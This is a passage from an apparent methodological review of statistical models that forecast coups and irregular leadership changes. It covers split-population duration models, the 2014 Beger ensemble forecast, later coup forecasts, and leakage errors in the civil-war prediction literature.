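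The separate constants do not suit monthly data on rare events. In *Back to the future*, Carter and Signorino (2010) point out that these constants can cause separation, which makes some estimates infinite. If no country has ever had an onset in month 217 of a spell, the model gives an onset in that month a probability of zero. Beger and colleagues' data have spells of up to about 700 months but only 45 irregular changes, so at least roughly 650 of the constants would have this problem. Carter and Signorino suggest adding t, t² and t³ to the logit instead, which takes only three coefficients.

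The count of time since the last event restarts after each event, so a country's fifth coup follows the same curve as its first unless the researcher also adds the number of earlier coups. If many countries' counts start in the same year, time since the last event rises with the calendar year, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of anything that changes for all countries at once, such as world oil prices.

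### Countries that may never have an onset

An ordinary duration model with a constant hazard implies that every country will eventually have an onset, which is hard to believe for coups in Switzerland. Cancer researchers had a similar problem around 1950, because some patients were cured and would never relapse, so they modelled patients as a mixture of two groups, cured and uncured. Criminologists later used the same model for released prisoners, and *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (Svolik 2008) used it to separate democracies that last because they are consolidated from those that have lasted only because of favourable circumstances.

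π is the share of countries that are immune, and 1 − π is the share at risk. (*Splitting It Up* uses π for the share at risk, so π and 1 − π are swapped in its formulas.) For countries at risk, f(t), S(t) and h(t) mean the same as before.

A spell can end in an onset only if the country is at risk, which has probability 1 − π, and the onset then comes at t with density f(t). The spell therefore contributes

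(1 − π) · f(t)

A spell still running at t could belong to an immune country, which stays quiet with certainty, or to a country at risk that has stayed quiet so far. It contributes

π + (1 − π) · S(t)

The likelihood is the product of these terms over all spells. As t grows, S(t) approaches zero, so the share of countries without an onset levels off at π.

For a country of unknown type, the hazard is the first expression divided by the second:

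(1 − π) · f(t) / [π + (1 − π) · S(t)]

Replacing f(t) with h(t) · S(t) splits this into two parts:

h(t) × (1 − π) · S(t) / [π + (1 − π) · S(t)]

The second part is the chance that a country is at risk, given that it has been quiet until time t. This chance falls over time because countries at risk have onsets and leave the quiet group.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 countries are immune (π = 0.6) and the other 400 have a constant hazard of 1% a month. After 60 months, S(t) for those 400 is exp(−0.6), or 0.549, so about 220 of them have had no onset. The 600 immune countries have had none either, so about 220 of the 820 countries without an onset are still at risk.

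| Quiet months | Chance of being at risk | Monthly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.40% |
| 12 | 37% | 0.37% |
| 60 | 27% | 0.27% |
| 120 | 17% | 0.17% |
| 240 | 6% | 0.06% |

The hazard falls by a third in five years although no country has become safer. A single constant hazard fitted to the same 60 months would be 0.33% a month, from about 180 onsets in 54,000 country-months. This is a third of the true figure for countries at risk and too high for the immune ones. An ordinary Weibull model would probably give an α below 1, which could look like evidence that governments grow more secure with age.

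*Splitting It Up* prints a formula for the hazard that counts the quiet months twice. It starts from the chance of being at risk after t quiet months, which already accounts for them, but then multiplies by f(t) and divides by a term containing S(t), as if the spell were only beginning. In the example, the formula gives 0.17% after 60 months, which is the correct figure for 120 months. Forecasts made this way would be too low for at-risk countries with long quiet spells, and the ranking could change as well.

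### Structural risk and immediate triggers

The immune share can differ between countries. A logistic regression, the risk equation, gives each country's chance of being at risk:

1 − π = 1 / [1 + exp(−zγ)]

where zγ is another weighted sum of predictors. The timing equation, λ = exp(−xβ), determines how soon an onset comes if the country is at risk.

Beger and colleagues put structural predictors, such as income, in the risk equation and event predictors, such as last month's protests, in the timing equation. They assign each predictor by whether it varies more between countries or over time. This split follows a common argument about coups. Belkin and Schofer, whose data *Splitting It Up* reanalyses, argue that weak institutions and a history of coups make a country vulnerable, while a short-term crisis determines when a coup occurs. They argue that a crisis cannot lead to a coup without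 the underlying weakness.

If a wave of protest triples the at-risk hazard from 1% to 3% a month, the monthly hazard rises from 0.8% to 2.4% in a country with an 80% chance of being at risk, and from 0.01% to 0.03% in a country with a 1% chance.

An ordinary logit with the same predictors would give similar results, because it multiplies the odds in both countries by the same factor. When the chance of being at risk is small, it is close to exp(zγ). Multiplying it by a constant hazard of exp(−xβ) gives exp(zγ − xβ), which is nearly what a logit with all the predictors in one sum would produce. The split-population model differs more from the logit when a country is almost certainly at risk, because worse structural conditions can then raise that chance very little. Quiet time also lowers the chance of being at risk in the split-population model, but it has no effect in a logit without a term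 for time.

Beger and colleagues separate the two kinds of predictors mainly to make the results easier to interpret. The model doesn't require the separation, and they note that a timing equation made up of structural predictors could fit well. But if protests entered the risk equation, a country could switch between "immune" and "at risk" every few months, which would make little sense. There are also technical reasons to keep the risk equation stable. *Exogenous time-varying covariates in double additive cure survival model* (2023) describes predictors that change over time as a challenge for this family of models, and cites earlier work that allowed them only in the timing equation.

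These models estimate whether a country is at risk in a given month. Immunity is not permanent, because even slow-moving predictors change. Beger and colleagues give the example of Canada, which might be immune in 2014 but at risk in 2015 after an unforeseen disaster.

### Telling immune countries from lucky ones

Nobody can observe immunity directly, so Beger and colleagues label a spell that ended in an onset as at risk throughout, and a spell still running as immune. This is cruder than the likelihood, in which a running spell could belong to either type. In the example, all 820 quiet countries would count as immune after 60 months, although 220 are at risk. Beger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but knew of no alternative, and they argue that most running spells are probably immune because so few end in an irregular change. In the example, 73% of the quiet countries are indeed immune,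 but a forecaster is trying to find the other 27%.

The labels can also leak information from the test period into the training data. Suppose a researcher labels all spells and then sets aside the years from 1996 for testing. If a country had a coup in 1998, it would be labeled as at risk in 1990, so the training data would contain information about the coup. Beger, Hill and colleagues advise researchers to set aside whole blocks of years and label the training data without using later events.

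Even data that are used perfectly may not reveal the immune share. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, explain that the data must cover a long enough period for everyone at risk to have had the event. Otherwise, immune cases can't be distinguished from those whose event is still to come. They cite a comparison of six cancer trials at two dates, in which early estimates of average survival from cure models could be noticeably higher or lower than later ones. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) warns that overly short studies can overestimate the immune share.

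Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a rule that divides the share of at-risk cases still without an event by the share of all cases still without one. A ratio below 0.05 suggests that the study is long enough. In the worked example, the ratio after 60 months is 0.549/0.820, or 0.67. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) notes that this rule doesn't give the minimum study length, but we can calculate it for the example, where the ratio reaches 0.05 after about 349 months, or 29 years. If the at-risk hazard were 0.3% a month instead of 1%, it would take about 97 years.

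An observation period that starts in 1955 might therefore be long enough for countries where coups are frequent but not for those where they are rare. A test on all countries together could hide this difference. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* argues that the period must be long enough for every value of the predictors. For political instability, that would include both rich democracies and poor autocracies.

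Beger and colleagues' check on left-censoring shows that the data may contain little information about who is immune. They fitted the same simple model twice, counting time from 1955 in one fit and from 1840 in the other. The table gives two coefficients from the risk equation, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Count from 1955 | Count from 1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Population excluded from power | 0.42 (1,620) | 0.79 (1.84) |
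| Military spending | −0.50 (244) | −1.27 (0.58) |
| AUC on the data used to fit the model | 0.772 | 0.771 |

When the data start in 1955, the estimates are compatible with almost any effect, yet the model ranks country-months as well as it does when the data start in 1840. A good AUC is therefore not evidence that the risk equation has correctly identified the immune countries. Starting in 1840 gives much more precise estimates, but Beger and colleagues were reluctant to do so because the older records have gaps. The Netherlands, for example, has no recorded leaders before 1875.

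Having more onsets helps only partly. The coup data in *Splitting It Up* contain 290 coups in 5,463 country-years, over six times as many events as the leadership data. In the log-logistic model, military rule and domestic instability clearly shorten the time until a coup, but none of the seven predictors in the risk equation is significant at the 5% level. The closest is Belkin and Schofer's index of structural coup risk, with a p-value of 0.07. This weakens the main argument for the model, because the index was meant to separate vulnerable countries from immune ones.

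The results also depend on the assumed shape of the hazard. In the worked example, immune countries made the overall hazard fall from 0.40% to 0.27%. The spells would look the same if no country were immune and every country's hazard fell along that same curve. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by assuming a particular shape for the at-risk hazard or by using predictors that help separate the groups. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) considers a third possibility, in which the risk that a democracy breaks down drops sharply at some point in its life. It finds that the risk of a coup and the risk of a takeover by the sitting government change differently over time, so a single curve for all kinds of breakdown could be wrong for both.

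The data may not show which shape is right. Beger, Hill and colleagues compared Weibull and log-logistic models of coups using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra coefficients. The scores were 1,329.9 and 1,331.2, too close to choose between the models. Some software can estimate the at-risk hazard without assuming its shape, but the packages they reviewed in 2017 could not handle predictors that change during a spell, so they could not use monthly event data. A forecaster could instead use a logit with t, t² and t³, which allows a flexible shape and monthly predictors but has no immune group. Since immunity is so hard to establish, this simpler model seems a sensible benchmark for any split-population forecast.

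### What case-control analysis leaves out

Case-control analysis treats each country-year as a separate observation and ignores their order. A control that has been quiet for five years counts the same as one quiet for forty, unless the researcher adds that time as a predictor. A duration model uses the whole sequence, including spells that haven't ended, and estimates the risk for each month without needing prior correction.

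A duration model normally needs predictor values for every country in every month, so it suits monthly forecasts based on machine-coded event data. Case-control sampling is better suited to testing new structural predictors that people have to code by hand.

Researchers can also combine duration models with case-control sampling. The Cox model compares each country that has an onset with the other countries whose spells have lasted as long, and its partial likelihood has the same form as the conditional likelihood for matched case-control data. A logit with a term for time is also a duration model, so a researcher can calculate the time since the last onset for every country-month, then sample the months without an onset and apply prior correction.

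## Duration-model forecasts of irregular leadership change and their results

Beger and colleagues appear to have been the first to forecast irregular leadership changes with split-population models. They doubted that one model could cover every such change, because an officers' conspiracy and a mass uprising have different causes. So they built seven small models on different themes, combined them into one forecast, and delivered it to the Political Instability Task Force on 8 May 2014.

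### The seven models

They divided their monthly data into three periods, with 44 usable onsets in all.

| Period | Purpose | Onsets |
|---|---|---|
| March 2001 to December 2009 | Fitting the seven models | 25 |
| January 2010 to April 2012 | Setting each model's weight | 11 |
| May 2012 to March 2014 | Testing the combined forecast | 8 |

Each model has its own risk and timing equations.

| Model | Predictors of being at risk | Predictors of timing | Weight | Monthly test AUC |
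|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagion | Political terror, acts of resistance, population, nearness of an election | Resistance and repression in nearby countries | 0.681 | 0.814 |
| Internal conflict | Income, autocracy, nearness of an election | Tension within the government, protests, mobile phones | 0.290 | 0.743 |
| Public discontent | Internet users, mobile phones, excluded population | Protests, hostile and friendly statements | 0.007 | 0.820 |
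| Leader characteristics | Months in power, irregular entry, foreign imposition | Dissidents' conflict and cooperation with the government | 0.006 | 0.776 |
| Global instability | Income, excluded population | Insurgency nearby, political competition, infant mortality | 0.006 | 0.726 |
| Protest | Military spending, intense conflict | Protests, low-level conflict at home and in similar states | 0.006 | 0.752 |
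| Financial | Income, political terror, resistance, population, nearness of an election | Inflation, international reserves | 0.006 | 0.787 |
| Ensemble | | | | 0.839 |

The global instability model is a loose monthly adaptation of the one by Goldstone and colleagues. "Excluded population" is the share of people whose ethnic group has no access to political power.

The seven models have 64 coefficients, including intercepts and shape parameters, all estimated from the same 25 onsets. Under the rule of ten events per coefficient, 25 onsets are enough for two or three. The team also chose its predictors from about 200 candidates, partly by how well they fitted, so the p-values are probably too small.

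### Why two models took nearly all the weight

To combine the models, the team used ensemble Bayesian model averaging, a method from weather forecasting that Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward (2012), in *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging*, brought to the social sciences. The combined forecast is a weighted average of the seven models' probabilities, after some rescaling:

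p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₇p₇

The weights add up to 1 and make the combined forecast fit the outcomes of the calibration period (here January 2010 to April 2012) as well as possible. A model therefore gets a large weight if it gives high probabilities to onsets that the other models miss.

Suppose that three models gave these probabilities to two onsets.

| Model | First onset | Second onset |
|---|---|---|
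| A | 5% | 0.1% |
| B | 4% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.1% | 3% |

If we ignore the quiet months, the best weights are 51% for A, 49% for C and zero for B. B has a higher average than C but adds nothing to what A already provides.

Something similar probably happened to the public discontent model. Its AUC in the calibration period was 0.832, slightly above the internal conflict model's 0.829, but its weight was 0.007, compared with 0.290 for the internal conflict model. Beger and colleagues explain that the method gives more weight to models with unusual forecasts and less to those that resemble others. The weights also depend on the sizes of the probabilities, which AUC does not measure.

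In the ensemble of seven models, the model of unrest in neighbouring countries gets about two-thirds of the weight, and the model of domestic protest and tension gets almost one-third. These weights are uncertain because they depend on only 11 onsets, and one or two different outcomes in 2010 or 2011 could have changed them a lot.

### Results on the test months

The ensemble's monthly AUC was 0.839, compared with 0.820 for the best single model, which was based on public discontent. With 8 onsets among some 3,770 country-months, this difference of 0.019 could easily be due to chance.

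The next table shows what happens when we turn the probabilities into warnings.

| Data | Cut point | Onsets caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test period, monthly | 0.016 | 2 of 8 | 25 | 7% |
| Test period, yearly | 0.076 | 4 of 8 | 5 | 44% |
| 2001 to 2014, monthly | 0.016 | 4 of 44 | 77 | 5% |
| 2001 to 2014, monthly | 0.0043 | 22 of 44 | 2,199 | 1% |

The two test rows somewhat overstate forecasting performance, because the team chose the cut points that gave the best balance of precision and recall on the test data, which a forecaster can't do in advance.

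Beger and colleagues say that the ensemble has a recall of about 25% and a precision of about 50%, if a warning counts as correct when an onset falls within six months of it. But these figures come from different data. The recall is from the test period, when the ensemble caught 2 of 8 onsets. The precision is from the table's third row, which includes the years used to fit the models. Of the 77 false alarms in that row, 38 fell within six months of an irregular change, so 42 of the 81 warnings (52%) count as correct. Recall in that row is only 9%. At the looser cut point, where the ensemble catches half of the onsets, the six-month rule raises precision from 1% to 4%.

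Even the 52% needs careful interpretation, because several monthly warnings can count towards the same onset, so the 42 correct warnings could come from a handful of crises. The team also doesn't state that a warning had to come before the onset. A warning issued three months after a coup would be within six months of an onset, but it wouldn't have helped anyone foresee that coup.

The team also converted its monthly probabilities into yearly ones to compare them with the Task Force's earlier models. The chance of at least one onset in a year is 1 minus the product of the monthly chances of no onset. With yearly probabilities, the ensemble's AUC rises to 0.959. The probability for December uses events from November, so this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of a forecast made a year ahead. If a leader fell in March, the yearly probability also seems to include April to December, when the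 unrest surrounding the change may have raised the estimated risk. The "years" also differ in length, because the test covers eight months of 2012, all of 2013 and three months of 2014. Goldstone and colleagues used predictors from two years before each onset, so 0.959 isn't comparable with their results.

The yearly test also casts doubt on the weights. The protest model had a weight of 0.006 but the highest yearly AUC, 0.986. It correctly predicted 7 of the 8 onsets, with two false alarms.

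Both tests may also suffer from the leak that *Splitting It Up* warns about, in which the at-risk labels reveal later events. Beger and colleagues describe using irregular changes up to March 2014 to label all spells, and only then selecting the training months. If they did not relabel those months, the training data marked Ukraine as at risk in 2009 because its president would fall in 2014. The size of this effect is unknown. Forecasts of months that had not yet happened don't have this problem, which makes them better evidence.

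### What the coefficients show

Most of the event predictors had effects in the direction we would expect. Because the counts enter as logarithms, a rise from 0 to 9 events a month adds 1 to the predictor. The last column shows how this rise changes the expected time until onset in a country at risk.

| Predictor | Model | Coefficient | p-value | Expected wait multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
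| Dissidents' material conflict with the government | Leader characteristics | −1.77 | <0.01 | 0.17 |
| Protests against the government | Internal conflict | −1.45 | <0.01 | 0.23 |
| Protests against the government | Public discontent | −0.98 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Friendly statements within the government | Public discontent | 0.97 | 0.03 | 2.6 |

The internal conflict model includes an interaction between protests, government tension and mobile phones, so its figure for protests applies only when either of the other two is zero. When all three are high, additional protests have a smaller effect.

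Low-level conflict in countries with similar political systems also shortened the time to irregular leadership change. Resistance in nearby countries, the ensemble's most heavily weighted source of timing, shortened it too, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.07). Hostile statements between dissidents and the government were associated with earlier onsets, but the association was not statistically significant. Among variables from outside the event data, high inflation led to earlier onsets and large international reserves delayed them.

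Low-level fighting at home seemed to have the opposite effect, with coefficients of 7.86 for conflict with ethnic groups (p = 0.93) and 11.67 for conflict with rebels (p = 0.89). With p-values this high, the estimates are no evidence for an effect. Beger and colleagues suggest that leaders who lack legitimacy can use such conflicts to strengthen their position, which may be true but isn't supported by these results.

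The equations for being at risk have a more serious problem. Some of their coefficients are enormous and very uncertain, which is typical of separation. In the leader characteristics model, the coefficient on the logarithm of months in power is 24.05, with a p-value of 0.54. Taken literally, this coefficient means that a one-unit rise multiplies the odds of being at risk by about 28 billion. The public discontent model has coefficients of −42.95 for internet users and 32.31 for mobile phones, with p-values above 0.6.

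A model with such coefficients classifies almost every country-month as either certainly at risk or certainly immune, even though the data leave the boundary unclear. The public discontent model, for example, gives Thailand a 100% chance of being at risk throughout. If the model wrongly classifies a country as immune, no number of protests can produce a warning, because the forecast multiplies the hazard by a near-zero probability of being at risk.

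Amadou Sanogo took power in Mali in a coup in March 2012 and lost it irregularly in April. The leader characteristics model would have wrongly given him practically no chance of being at risk in the first month, because its coefficient for leaders who entered irregularly is −20.04.

The contagion model has more plausible estimates, with significant coefficients for political terror (1.53) and acts of resistance (1.56). Since this model has most of the weight, the ensemble avoids the worst of the problem. But the ensemble also includes the internal conflict model, which has coefficients of −14.95 for income and 19.12 for the nearness of an election, with p-values of about 0.9.

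### The forecast for April to September 2014

For the forecast itself, the team used data up to March 2014 to estimate each country's risk in each of the next six months, then combined the six figures into one probability. In the revised version of the report, which the team compiled in 2018, these countries had the highest probabilities:

| Country | Chance of an irregular change |
|---|---|
| Ukraine | 28% |
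| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 19% |
| Yemen | 10% |
| Egypt | 7% |
| Thailand | 6% |
| Guinea | 5% |
| India, Turkey | 4% each |
| Ten others, including Libya and Russia | 3% each |
| Mali, Israel | 2% each |

The 20 probabilities add up to about 1.2, which is the expected number of onsets across all 20 countries. If the countries' risks were independent, there would be a 28% chance of no onset in any of them.

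Ukraine ranked first partly because it had just had an irregular change, in February. Six of the 45 changes in the data came within a year of a previous one in the same country, a rate of roughly 1% a month, compared with 0.17% overall. Ukraine then replaced its interim leader through an election, which counts as a regular change.

Thailand's army took power on 22 May 2014. That day, *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), a post on the team's blog, Predictive Heuristics, celebrated the forecast and listed Thailand fourth, with a probability of about 9%. The revised report puts it fifth, at 6%. The journal version by Beger and colleagues states only that Thailand was among the ten highest. The revision made the success look smaller. But the revised report was not final in May, since its notes on Libya describe fighting in July.

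When a reader pointed out that 9% is a low probability, Beger replied on Predictive Heuristics that it was 50 times the base rate. That figure compares a six-month probability with a monthly rate. The six-month base rate is about 1%, so Thailand's risk was about nine times the average in the original forecast and about six times in the revised one.

A random ranking of 168 countries would have had a 3% chance of placing the country where a given coup occurred in its top five, so the coup is some evidence that the ranking was informative. But the reader also objected that anyone who followed the news could have listed the likely countries. Protests had gone on in Thailand for six months, and Jay Ulfelder, a political scientist who published yearly coup forecasts, had ranked it tenth for 2014.

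The timing weakens the claim further. On 7 May, the day before the team delivered its report, a Thai court removed the prime minister. The team noted in the report that this would count as an irregular change. The model used no data from after March, but readers received the forecast when the crisis was already at its height.

### Monthly forecasts and the Yemen review

Ward and Beger (2017), in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, describe how they reduced the delay in releasing their forecasts. The 2014 forecast came out five weeks into its six-month window. During 2015 they issued a new forecast every month, between five days and two weeks into each window.

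The forecast for January to June 2015 apparently missed that schedule because the team was adding data from the 1990s. Its highest probabilities, 5.8% for Burkina Faso, 5.5% for Egypt and 4.4% for Ukraine, were much lower than a year earlier. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* lists seven countries and says that such a list should include half of all onsets on average. The seven probabilities add up to 0.30, which would imply about 0.6 onsets worldwide in six months if the list covered half of them. The 2001 to 2014 data contain about 1.7 per six months. Either the probabilities were too low or the list covered a smaller share of onsets than the team thought.

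Yemen was not on the list, though its president, Abd-Rabbu Mansour Hadi, resigned in January 2015 after Houthi rebels had taken the capital. He withdrew the resignation in February and fled to Saudi Arabia in March. Using data up to December 2014, the model ranked Yemen 33rd of about 150 to 160 countries, roughly in the top fifth, but the 2014 forecast had ranked it third.

The team tried to find out why Yemen had fallen so far. It found that Yemen ranked higher only when three conditions held together:

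- The data started in 2001. News volume was much lower in the 1990s, and the team suspected that its correction for this was inadequate.
- The models were those of 2014. The 2015 versions lacked a few variables that were unavailable for the 1990s.
- The excluded population had the value used in 2014. The original data on ethnic groups ended in 2010 and put Yemen's excluded share at zero. A procedure for filling in missing values had raised it to about 20% from 2011.

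The filled-in values varied within years even though the variable was yearly, so they were clearly an artefact. When the team carried the last real value forward instead, Yemen's ranking dropped. The model had been right to rank Yemen high in 2014, but the ranking depended partly on a data error. The erroneous values may have been closer to the truth than the official figure, because the ethnic data recorded no power divisions in Yemen at all.

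The event data did pick up part of the crisis. After mass protests in August 2014, Yemen rose to ninth in the September forecast. That September, the Houthis took the capital and the prime minister resigned. Yemen's rank then fell even as the situation grew worse. Data from January would probably have raised it again, but by then Hadi had resigned. The review led to no major change in the models. Predictive Heuristics reports that out-of-sample AUCs were in the high 0.8s by then, but that precision was still a problem.

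### A neural network as a rival

In 2021, a group of developers reported that their recurrent neural network had higher AUCs than both the 2014 ensemble and its 2015 successor when tested on the same periods, for forecasts of the next month and of the next six months. The network processes each country's months in order and can learn from the sequence. Its inputs include GDELT article counts and about 1,600 World Bank indicators. Another network compresses the indicators.

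The test period for the one-month comparison had only 8 onsets, so the comparison can't establish much. In a longer test, from 2012 to 2020, the network had an AUC of 0.774 for the next month, against 0.699 for a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. This is better evidence that the network improves on a standard method. The longer test is less informative about the ensemble, because the developers used a broader definition of irregular change. They counted 94 changes, at three times the earlier monthly rate, and included David Cameron's resignation after the Brexit referendum. They also filled gaps in the World Bank data by interpolating between years, so some inputs may have used figures from later years.

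### Coup forecasts after 2015

Beger and Ward later forecast coups with simpler yearly models that had no immune group and used no machine-coded event data. *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (Ward and Beger, 2017) gave Burundi the highest risk of a coup attempt, at 12%. Turkey, where a coup had failed the year before, had a 10% risk.

Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017) averages forecasts from a random forest and a lasso regression, which shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. It forecasts successful and failed coups separately, then calculates the chance of either. In tests on data from 2007 to 2016, the models had an AUC of 0.806 for any coup attempt, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.052, and most warnings were false.

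The probabilities were likely too high. They implied about five attempts in 2017, but there had been only two to four a year since 2001, and one in 2016. Ward and Beger acknowledge this and attribute it to training data from decades when coups were more common. The models also gave the United States a 2% risk, or one attempt every 50 years, mainly because its infant mortality is high for a rich country.

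Missing data were another weakness. The analysis left out about 30% of coup attempts since 1960, mostly because economic figures were missing. Many of the missing country-years were in newly independent states, where coups are especially likely. The team also left out military budgets and election dates because the records were patchy or hard to use. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* argues that military spending and government revenue are leading signals, since officers may turn on a government that can no longer pay them.

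The 2020 forecasts used random forests and richer data on political institutions. According to Predictive Heuristics, test forecasts for 2010 to 2019 had an AUC of 0.810, almost the same as in 2017. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.047, about four times the 0.012 expected from random guessing. Only 18 country-years in that test had an attempt, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

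### Coup forecasts in 2026

No public coup forecast seems to have run continuously through late 2026. The Predictive Heuristics site still shows the probabilities for 2020. CoupCast, started by the charity One Earth Future, came closest to a permanent service. Each month it estimated the chance that a coup would overthrow each national leader, as *Predicting Regime Change* describes. CoupCast moved to the University of Central Florida in December 2021, and Jonathan Powell at the University of Kentucky later directed it. The original public data files stop in August 2021. Its staff planned to relaunch it in spring 2025, but there is no sign that this happened.

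CoupCast's record is also hard to judge from individual cases. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, notes that CoupCast showed a significant risk for Mali in May 2022, when the ruling junta said it had stopped a coup. Observers doubted that there had been a plot, so the case is neither a clear hit nor a clear false alarm.

EIFO, Denmark's export and investment fund, has filled part of the gap by publishing a model of political risk for 2025 that includes coup attempts. The model omits Afghanistan, Yemen, Somalia and South Sudan, which are among the most fragile states, because EIFO lacked the data to score them.

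Human forecasters are an alternative to models. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* (2025) asked a crowd in April 2025 about the next six months. The army took power in Madagascar that October, and the initiative resolved the question as "yes". The crowd's final forecast was 28%. The question's notes list nine successful African coups from 2020 to 2023. Averaged over the 63 months before the question opened, that gives a 58% chance of at least one in six months. The crowd had reasons to go lower, since the notes list no coup after 2023 and little of the six months remained at the final forecast. One question can't show whether the crowd was well calibrated.

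A new forecaster could at least test predictions against the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which lists 1,161 successful coups, failed attempts and conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026.

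## Comparisons of predictors and algorithms on held-out data

Public forecasts cover too few coups and wars to show which predictors or algorithms work best, so researchers fit models to part of the historical record and compare how well they predict the rest. Such comparisons are easy to get wrong, and in two well-known cases critics reran the analysis and rejected its main conclusion.

### Statistical significance and predictive value

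In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) examined two of the best-known models of civil war, Fearon and Laitin's and Collier and Hoeffler's (2004). They removed the variables one at a time and found that a variable's statistical significance was a poor guide to how much it improved predictive accuracy. Neither model forecast well.

More data tend to shrink the p-value of any variable with a real effect, but they do not change how well the variable separates onsets from quiet years, and its predictive value depends on that separation. Suppose that 190 of 10,000 country-years have an onset, and that a trait is present in 30% of those 190 and in 20% of the rest. The odds ratio is 1.7, with a p-value below 0.001. But the trait alone has an AUC of only 0.55, and 2.8% of country-years with the trait have an onset, compared with 1.9% of all country-years.

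Chiba and Gleditsch (2017), in *The shape of things to come?*, added five measures of inequality between ethnic groups to a monthly model of wars over territory. The size of the largest group facing discrimination was significant at the 1% level and, at its highest value, multiplied the odds of an onset by almost 8. Yet with a cut point of 1% a month, adding all five measures raised the number of onsets caught in the data used to fit the model only from 38 to 41 out of 74.

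Researchers disagree about what a failed forecast implies about a theory. Ward and colleagues argue only that policy advice based on a model is a kind of prediction, so the model's predictive record matters. Beck, King and Zeng went further, according to *Forecasting Civil Wars* (Blair and Sambanis 2020), and wrote that causal theories that fail to forecast are of "dubious validity and marginal value". That seems too strong, because a real cause can be too rare to improve forecasts much. In the Task Force's model, for example, having many neighbours in conflict raised the risk sharply, but few onsets occurred in such countries.

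### Random forests against logistic regression

Poor forecasts might also come from the algorithm. In *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2016) compared these two algorithms on 7,140 country-years, 116 of which had a civil war onset. Each tree in a random forest repeatedly splits the country-years into smaller groups, using one predictor at a time.

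The random forest had an AUC of 0.91. The logistic models had AUCs of 0.77 with Fearon and Laitin's predictors, 0.80 with Hegre and Sambanis's, and 0.82 with Collier and Hoeffler's. Muchlinski and colleagues reported that in a second test, on years after 2000, the random forest predicted 9 of 20 onsets and the logistic models predicted none.

The AUC of 0.91 came from ten-fold cross-validation. The researcher splits the data at random into ten parts, fits the model to nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing once. The average score estimates how well the model would do on new data, provided that each test part plays no role in building the model tested on it.

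Yu Wang (2018), in a comment with the same title, noticed that the area under the forest's published curve was clearly larger than 0.91. It was 0.97, because Muchlinski and colleagues had drawn the curve with a forest fitted to all the data, including the country-years it was predicting. Their claim that the forest predicted nearly every onset rested on the same mistake. With proper cross-validation, the AUC was indeed 0.91, but the forest missed a substantial number of onsets.

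In *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018) showed how testing mistakes create false accuracy. They generated 2,000 observations with a 5% event rate and 90 predictors that were pure noise. No model can beat guessing on such data, but some testing procedures made a random forest appear to.

| Procedure | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fit to 1,500 observations, test on the other 500 | About right |
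| Ten-fold cross-validation | About right |
| Split into folds, then discard non-events from the training folds only | About right |
| Discard non-events first, then split into folds | Too high |
| Discard non-events and tune the model in one cross-validation, then report its score on the training data | Much too high |
| Apply that tuned model to the 500 unused observations | About right |

Discarding non-events before the split makes the test folds half events and half non-events. Random guessing then has a precision of 50% instead of 5%.

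Tuning means trying several settings, such as the number of predictors each tree considers at a split, and keeping the best. If the researcher uses the same test folds to choose the setting and to report its score, part of that score is luck. For example, if 20 settings are equally good and chance shifts each AUC independently by about 0.03, the best of the 20 will on average look almost 0.06 better than it is. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the settings within the training data and using each test fold only once, to score the chosen setting.

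Neunhoeffer and Sternberg then fitted the forest to the real data for 1945 to 1989 and tested it on 1990 to 2000. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.43 on the training data but only 0.07 on the later years. That is still several times better than random guessing if the base rate in those years was close to the overall 1.6%, but far below the accuracy the original paper reported.

They also found that the code posted for the test on years after 2000 drew 737 probabilities at random from the forecasts for the training data and compared them with the later outcomes, so it did not forecast those years.

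Muchlinski and colleagues replied in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2018) that a member of their team had posted the wrong code and data for this test and then lost parts of the originals. They rebuilt the test and got similar results, which differed from the originals partly because they had filled in missing values with a random procedure. They accepted Yu Wang's correction of the figures but stood by their conclusion because the cross-validated AUC of 0.91 still held.

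They also objected to splitting the data at 1989, because the end of the Cold War changed the pattern of civil wars. That change could explain some of the drop in accuracy, but a forecaster in 1989 would have faced it without warning, so the split is a hard but fair test. Muchlinski and colleagues themselves cite a study by Colaresi and Mahmood that split the same data in 1989 and still favoured random forests.

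Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, offer the best evidence on whether complex algorithms predict civil war better than logistic regression. They examined 12 papers on the subject and found errors in 4, including every paper that claimed a clear advantage for complex algorithms. The cause was leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

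The correction also affected the critics' results. Yu Wang had reported an AUC of 0.94 for boosted trees, which the algorithm builds one after another to correct earlier errors. Kapoor and Narayanan found that the correction shrank the gap between Wang's best model and logistic regression from 0.14 to 0.01.

Filling in missing data can cause leakage. If a researcher estimates missing incomes from all the other variables, including whether a war began, before splitting the data, the estimated incomes in the test years may contain information about the outcome. To prevent this, the researcher has to split the data first and base the estimates on the training part alone.

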